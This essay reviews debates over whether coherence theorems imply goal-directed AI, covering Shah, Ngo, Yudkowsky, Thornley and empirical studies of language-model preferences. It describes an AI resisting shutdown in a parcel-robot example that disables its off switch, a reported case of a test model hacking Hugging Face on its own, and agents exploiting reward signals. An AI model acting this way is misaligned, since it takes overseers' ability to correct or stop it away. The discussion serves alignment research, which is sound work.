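AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote two weeks later, claims only that systems with a minimal level of goal-directedness to begin with appear to face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace's essay notes that humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, although well-designed machines have sometimes quickly done what took evolution and culture far longer.

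A commenter pointed out that a creature might find a simple fix for one particular money pump and stop there. The fruit trader could learn to refuse that one round of swaps while keeping its circular preferences, and it would then be under less pressure to resolve them.

### Ngo's reply about health points

In the discussion under Grace's essay, Ngo wrote that the main gap was the lack of an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser. He thought a better argument about probabilities would not fill it. If we define such an agent by its behaviour, Shah's construction applies. Grace refers to internal preferences instead, but a footnote in the essay suggests that something is a preference, roughly, if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across many circumstances. Ngo thought this went back to defining the agent by its behaviour.

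Ngo compared utility to health points in video games, where characters die when their points reach zero. You could prove theorems about health points in some class of games, for instance that having more is always good. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points, and the theorems would make our understanding of health look more precise than it is.

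Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, liked the analogy but drew a different lesson from it. He thought it would be a big advance if someone proved that doctors doing triage should act as though patients had health points, and that similar injuries took similar numbers of points from different patients, even if "damage" remained vague. Ngo agreed that the concept of health points could help with triage. But he worried about engineers who try to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because the concept doesn't describe cells or metabolism. In his view, people who design AI systems in terms of utilities make a similar mistake.

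Another participant, adamShimi, thought utility functions could still work if researchers added structure that excluded the meaningless ones, such as a function that encodes one exact trajectory. Ngo was doubtful, noting that symbolic AI, an older attempt to build intelligence from explicit formal rules, had tried to map internal concepts onto mathematics and failed badly. He didn't consider the comparison decisive.

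Ngo's reply is strongest against self-reform, since we can't say when a machine will fix its preferences without knowing what they are. It is weaker against the other two routes. The owner of Assistant-Bot can see the extra dollar leaving their account each week without any theory of the bot's mind, and has a reason to fix or replace it. Grace makes a related point in another footnote, about an AI that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you and the AI together could have done better. You have a reason to change the AI even though it is coherent by its own standards.

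### Reinforcement learning against circular preferences

A 2026 comment on Shah's post, apparently from Yudkowsky, argues that Shah's objection missed the original point, and appeals to how agents are produced. If an AI learns in almost any environment where its score depends on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will score worse. Evolution also selects against such strategies, which is why animals mostly behave as though they rank what they want. An AI with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades is conceivable, but reinforcement learning would eliminate it.

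Suppose an agent starts each training episode with an apple, and its reward is the value of the fruit and money it has at the end. Going once around the circle of one-cent swaps costs it three cents, while refusing to trade costs nothing. If it circles in half of its episodes, those episodes score three cents less than the others, so the algorithm adjusts the agent to make circling less likely. After enough episodes it hardly ever circles. This happens whether the agent was confused about fruit or had a coherent preference for circular trades, because circling loses three cents either way.

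Now suppose the trainers add a reward worth two cents for every completed swap. A full round of three swaps earns six cents and costs three, so it leaves the agent better off than refusing. The same algorithm then teaches the agent to keep repeating the round, because training removes waste as measured by the trainers' reward.

The commenter cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a practical example. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the company on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). The commenter argues that an AI whose preferences concerned arbitrary local decisions would have been too incoherent to carry out such a hack.

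A reply, apparently by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, splits the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that still has to be supplied. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources in the way people fear. On this account, Shah's point was only that the argument needs both claims. For example, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random, and being very good at that wouldn't make it dangerous in this way.

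The reply's writer accepts that training can fill the gap. Developers already train AI systems to care about outcomes, especially through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that can be checked automatically. The writer strongly expects powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees that they will, and the writer thinks the possibility that they won't is important for alignment research. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why technical alignment is hard, likewise lists "consequentialist preferences" among three apparent cruxes between its author and the more pessimistic Yudkowsky.

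Another commenter complained that the title of Shah's post was false and had misled many people. The person who replied defended the title. In Yudkowsky's essay, a coherent agent is one that does well by its own preferences, whatever they are. If coherence were redefined as being effective at bringing about future outcomes, goal-directedness would follow, but only because the new definition already included most of it.

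The reply is right about the structure of the argument. The 2026 comment gives a good reason to expect that AI trained on outcomes won't lose money by trading in circles, but this reason is the additional premise Shah had asked for. Shah had told an earlier commenter that once someone adds a reason such as "humans will want goal-directed agents", the conclusion follows and the construction with the twitching robot no longer matters. Shah also came to think it more likely that deep reinforcement learning would lead to very capable AI, and so expected goal-directed systems more than before, but still didn't think it clear that the method produces them.

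The training argument is also limited because reinforcement learning penalises only behaviour that reduces reward during training, as the three-move machine illustrates. If no training episode takes place on a Tuesday, the AI with the unusual preference about red balls will lose no reward for it.

### Useful agents that care about their actions

If the goals come from training, developers might be able to train agents to pursue something other than outcomes. A pseudonymous post on the website LessWrong in May 2026 argues that they can, and that such agents could be useful. The author disputes the argument that useful AIs won't be exploitable, so they must be utility maximisers, and will therefore accept no moral limits and grab all the resources they can. The author replies that a utility function can cover an agent's actions as well as the state of the world.

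The main example is a trading system. Start with a reference agent that cares only about profit. Then build a second agent that looks at what the profit-seeker would do and follows these rules:

- If the profit-seeker would make a legal trade, copying it has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0.
- If the profit-seeker would make an illegal trade, making no trade has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0.

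This applies Shah's construction to a policy that somebody might pay for. If 3 of every 100 trades the profit-seeker wants to make are illegal, the second agent makes only the other 97. It maximises expected utility, so it satisfies the VNM axioms, and it has no reason to break the law for money.

The post also suggests limiting the options an agent considers. A chess program that chooses only among legal moves can play far better than any human without ever trying to hack its opponent. A commenter under Shah's post had described how this could go wrong. A program that learns to search more positions may use up the computer's memory, and the operating system may then shut down other programs to free some. With more memory, the chess program searches better and wins more, so training could reinforce this memory use although the program has no information about other programs. The case is hypothetical,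 but it shows that limiting a program to legal moves doesn't keep all of its effects inside the game.

Ngo admits that agents with preferences over actions may be harder to train, because results are often easier to grade than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of each day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One workaround is to train a profit-seeking agent first, then train a second agent to imitate it within the rules. Ngo guesses, very roughly, that this would double the cost. It also requires building the profit-seeking agent, which could be dangerous if it is superintelligent. With very advanced systems, overseers may be unable to tell whether the agent is obeying a rule such as "don't deceive us".

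The post describes a partial precedent, a training method called MONA. It trains an agent on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's assessment of its action, and leaves out later rewards. This is meant to stop the agent from planning several steps ahead to exploit the reward signal. The author expects leading AI companies to want constrained agents for ordinary commercial work, but worries that a race to superintelligence could make them unwilling to pay the extra cost. The author also doesn't know how anyone would check that an agent's constraints will hold as it becomes more capable.

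The 2026 comment makes this last worry more pressing. Training that rewards only profit will gradually remove both a trader's reluctance to break the law and its tendency to make circular trades, because both lower its score. The trader will stay law-abiding only if its trainers can recognise illegal trades and penalise them.

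## How much alignment research should rest on the theorems

If the reason to expect goal-directed AI lies in how people train it, the theorems matter less. About a year after publishing the 2018 post, Shah endorsed another reviewer's view that its value lay in "constraining the types of valid arguments" for worrying about goal-directed AI. Shah held that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions and that nobody can prove them from the VNM theorem.

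To show why, Shah imagined a universe without chance, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. The case for AI risk should still hold there. But without lotteries the theorem requires little more than transitivity, and it would be very odd if a catastrophe followed from that.

Shah sees the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a full description of an arbitrary chooser has 45 entries, while a transitive chooser needs only a ranking of the ten outcomes. If the chooser obeys the axioms, ten utilities are enough to determine its choices among the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. But the theorem allows any ten utilities, and whether an AI is dangerous depends on which outcomes have high utility.

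Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical models of learning agents, also reviewed the post. She accepted the objection but argued that if the theorem's assumptions are too weak to imply anything about goal-directed behaviour, researchers should look for better ones. She thought goal-directed agents were worth studying because humanity may need them to defend against dangerous AI, and because a system can become goal-directed even if nobody designed it to be.

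Shah replied that a system can plan without seeking power, as Google Maps does. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works inside a model its makers supplied. An agent that has to build its own detailed model of the world will discover that resources and survival are useful for almost anything. A better theorem could include this kind of assumption, although an agent can know that resources are useful without wanting to use them. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) is much less hopeful about such research. Its author suspects that the focus on strongly coherent agents set the field back, and that most safety work on them, including decision theory, won't apply to real systems.

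### Whether expected utility theory predicts anything

Yudkowsky puts more weight on expected utility than Shah or Kosoy, though less on the theorems than his critics often assume. In the first of MIRI's 2021 text conversations about alignment, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could become very good at science without becoming good at pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills have so much in common that training for one produces the other. Ngo thought that the ability to plan comes in degrees, and that an AI could understand the world better than people do while being much less inclined to act on that understanding.

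In their second conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what a human's utility function is defined over, a question Ngo wrote in 2019 that the theorems leave open. Yudkowsky said that understanding utility functions takes practice, such as working out a few dozen times how to pump money from an agent whose choices violate expected utility. Ngo then described an agent that turns down money because of its sense of honour. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might see honour as helping the agent along a path through time to some destination. When Ngo said that people often don't think of their moral instincts this way, Yudkowsky called that a defect in their self-understanding, not a departure from planning. He may be right about honour, but an observer can find a destination for almost any refusal, so his reply doesn't tell us which refusals would count against the theory.

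Ngo had doubts about such theories before this debate. His 2018 essay *Realism about rationality* contrasts momentum, which has a short exact formula, with evolutionary fitness, which is real and useful but has no simple equation that gives its value for any organism. Ngo suspected intelligence was more like fitness. In 2021 he therefore asked Yudkowsky which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory.

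Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence, since evolution trained humans to survive on the savannah and they went to the moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions. Yudkowsky answered that new predictions are rare because the theory predicts things people already knew from common sense, namely that they want some things more than others, think some events likelier than others, and combine the two when they choose. He did give one prediction about AI: if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible futures, and roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources between competing plans.

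Ngo found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for future AI made so few predictions that anyone could check now. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and that refusing to reason from them means relying on another, unstated theory. Ngo thought the shortage of examples made the lack of predictions more worrying, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know.

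Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in writing, in an exchange that appears at the start of the conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was judging expected utility as if it were Newtonian gravity, when it is more like probability theory or calculus. With calculus, we ask how we know that the planets fit it, rather than looking for a bold prediction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, and that novel predictions help him tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". Calculus doesn't need this test because physicists can say exactly how it applies to planets.

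A commenter answered Ngo's challenge with an example from biology. Many bacteria can turn substance A into B and B back into A, but doing both in a loop wastes energy. The commenter predicted that we can assign a value to each substance, including the ones that carry energy, so that the cell suppresses any reaction that reduces total value. No such values could fit a cell that ran both halves of the loop, just as no values for the three cities could fit the taxi trips. The commenter hadn't seen any data on this and expected exceptions in signalling, where cells burn energy to respond quickly. But if biologists found a cell wasting energy for no purpose they could identify, that would count heavily against the theory.

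This is a real prediction because the commenter specified the outcomes, as amounts of particular chemicals, before looking at the behaviour. Yudkowsky's other examples lack this step.

The argument Yudkowsky gave in 2021 may not depend on the theorems. In Shah's summary, people keep improving AI until it can make plans that reshape the world. The simplest way to get such plans is to forecast consequences and search for ways around obstacles, and selecting for this ability doesn't determine which goals the plans serve. None of these steps is a coherence theorem. Shah strongly agreed that high-impact plans need this kind of reasoning, but was more hopeful that people could direct it toward an acceptable goal.

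### Thornley's objection to the theorems themselves

Shah and Ngo accept that the theorems prove roughly what people say they prove, but dispute what follows. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), however, Elliott Thornley reviews the theorems that AI safety writers cite and finds none that links failing to maximise expected utility to pursuing dominated strategies in the way those writers suppose.

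The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky referred readers to for the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley attacks completeness, the axiom that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

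Such a gap seems to open the way to a money pump:

1. You have the egg and a dollar. Someone offers you the album in exchange, and since you don't prefer what you have, you may accept.
2. Someone then offers you the egg, without the dollar, for the album. You don't prefer the album, so you may accept again.

You would now have the egg without the dollar, which you like less than the egg with the dollar. Thornley's solution is never to choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg with the dollar, so you refuse the egg without it and keep the album. You lose nothing by following this rule, since you had no preference between the album and the egg.

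Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows which offers are coming, thinks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Without foresight, you might turn down A and be left with only B, which is worse than A, and C, which is worse still. The rule forbids both. With foresight, you would have kept A because turning it down led only to worse options.

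This gap also affects the arguments for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

One commenter objected that by this reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, since Arrow's theorem also depends on assumptions that someone could reject. Thornley answered that he had taken the definition of a coherence theorem from earlier authors, and that nothing meets it. The commenter is right that a theorem with assumptions is still a theorem. But under that definition, a coherence theorem must show that any agent who isn't a maximiser risks a loss, and a proof that assumes completeness can't show this for agents whose preferences are incomplete.

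johnswentworth and David Lorell give a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences may have a reason to complete them. Such an agent can be modeled as a committee of two that accepts a trade only if neither member objects. Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives the first member 3 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. Without a prior agreement, the committee would refuse either offer and gain nothing. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The committee then chooses as if it were adding up its members' utilities, so its preferences are no longer incomplete. The argument is convincing for agents that resemble such a committee, but preferences can be incomplete without a disagreement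 between members who can make deals.

Thornley went on to use incomplete preferences in a proposal for AI that doesn't resist shutdown. Consider a robot that sorts parcels, and whose owner has a 50% chance of switching it off at noon. If it leaves the switch alone, it sorts 40 parcels by noon or 100 by evening. It could also spend time disabling the switch, which would guarantee that it runs until evening but cost it 10 parcels:

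| | Parcels if it stops at noon | Parcels if it runs until evening | Chance of running until evening | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 40 | 100 | 50% | 70 |
| Disable the switch | 30 | 90 | 100% | 90 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of parcels disables its off switch so that it can run longer. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Such a robot compares runs that end at noon only with each other, and does the same for runs that end in the evening. Leaving the switch alone is better in both comparisons, so the robot has no reason to sacrifice parcels for a longer run. This design could not work for advanced agents if they had to have complete preferences, so the dispute over the completeness axiom affects which safety research is worth doing. It is still unknown whether training can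 produce such gaps in the preferences of very capable systems and whether those systems will keep them.

### Measuring coherence in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how coherent AI systems are by asking 23 language models questions close to those the VNM theorem assumes an agent can answer. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For a selection of the 124,750 possible pairs, they asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation.

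The largest models were very consistent: their preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

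These results are evidence that language models don't answer such questions at random, but they depend on how the researchers designed the study. The prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so the researchers assume Ngo's first definition, preferences over states. Mazeika and colleagues treat more confident answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference, so the forced choice hides the preference gaps that interest Thornley. To tell a gap from indifference, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's answer changes. They also note that GPT-4o, whose answers implied that it valued lives in some countries far above lives in others, may deny this if asked outright.

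Their results on money over time show how much the definition of an outcome matters. They found that larger models increasingly fit hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a model values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months of delay):

| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,150 two months later |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 arrives today | 1,000 | 958 |
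| $1,000 arrives in 12 months | 455 | 479 |

A year ahead, the model prefers to wait for the $1,150, but when the year is up, it prefers the $1,000. It would pay a cent to switch to the larger sum and another cent to switch back, although its answers on any one day are transitive. The model is incoherent if outcomes are defined by date, such as "money on 1 March", but not if they are defined by delay, such as "money after two months' wait". The experiment didn't test for this reversal in preference directly, because it always offered $1,000 immediately as one of the options, but a hyperbolic discount curve implies it.

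Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means every mistake is systematic, and a score of 1 means the mistakes follow no consistent direction.

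They usually sampled at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer ones were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest. Averaging several answers helped, since an average of 32 has about 3% of the variance of a single answer.

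Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they acknowledge that bias exists only relative to a target, and a simple case shows how much depends on this. Suppose a model is asked 30 times whether it would accept being shut down, and refuses 24 times. Score each answer 1 if it hits the target and 0 if it misses:

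| Target | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Refuse shutdown | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The same 30 answers can count as mostly systematic or mostly erratic, depending on what we think the model should have done. The open-ended safety questions had no target, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied.

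In cases like this one, the measure equals the share of answers that hit the target, so a model becomes more "incoherent" as it gets better. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises the related objection that a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would count as extremely incoherent although it almost never failed, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. The critic also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the results don't show how a superintelligent system would behave. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that an explanation independent of the models tested would fit the results equally well.

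In a reply, the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The finding about long reasoning holds up better against these criticisms than the claims about size. But the researchers believed that the training objectives behind their tasks were sound, and they expect systematic error to dominate where objectives are badly specified. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about an AI that has learned the wrong goal, the case that worries Yudkowsky.

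### Ngo's later theories of agency

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo offers a different explanation of coherence, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarianism is his central example. Someone who cares about honesty, fairness and their friends may come to value all three as ways of making people happier. An AI trained to be helpful and honest could similarly start to treat both as instances of some larger goal that nobody intended.

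On this account, a preference for simplicity pushes an agent toward coherence, so the agent could become more coherent without anyone exploiting it. The account also starts from values the agent already has, rather than deriving goals from intelligence alone. Its weakness is that many broad goals could fit the same narrow values, and it doesn't predict which one an AI would adopt, or whether the AI would adopt any.

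By 2025 Ngo was looking for principles that apply equally to parts of a mind, whole people and organisations. In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, he argues that expected utility maximisation is a poor foundation because maximisers don't combine well into larger agents. Suppose two people choose a restaurant by adding up their utilities. One prefers the Italian place by 3 units and the other the Thai place by 5, so the Thai place wins. But the first person can get their way by claiming a preference of 10. Ngo proposes thinking of agents as coalitions, whose members need decision procedures that don't reward such exaggeration.

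Ngo wrote more recently in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he still believes the principles of agency are scale-free, and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on alignment. He also praised a research organisation for taking seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence remain to be discovered. This is closer to Yudkowsky's outlook than Ngo's 2018 essay was, although Ngo is looking for those theories outside expected utility.
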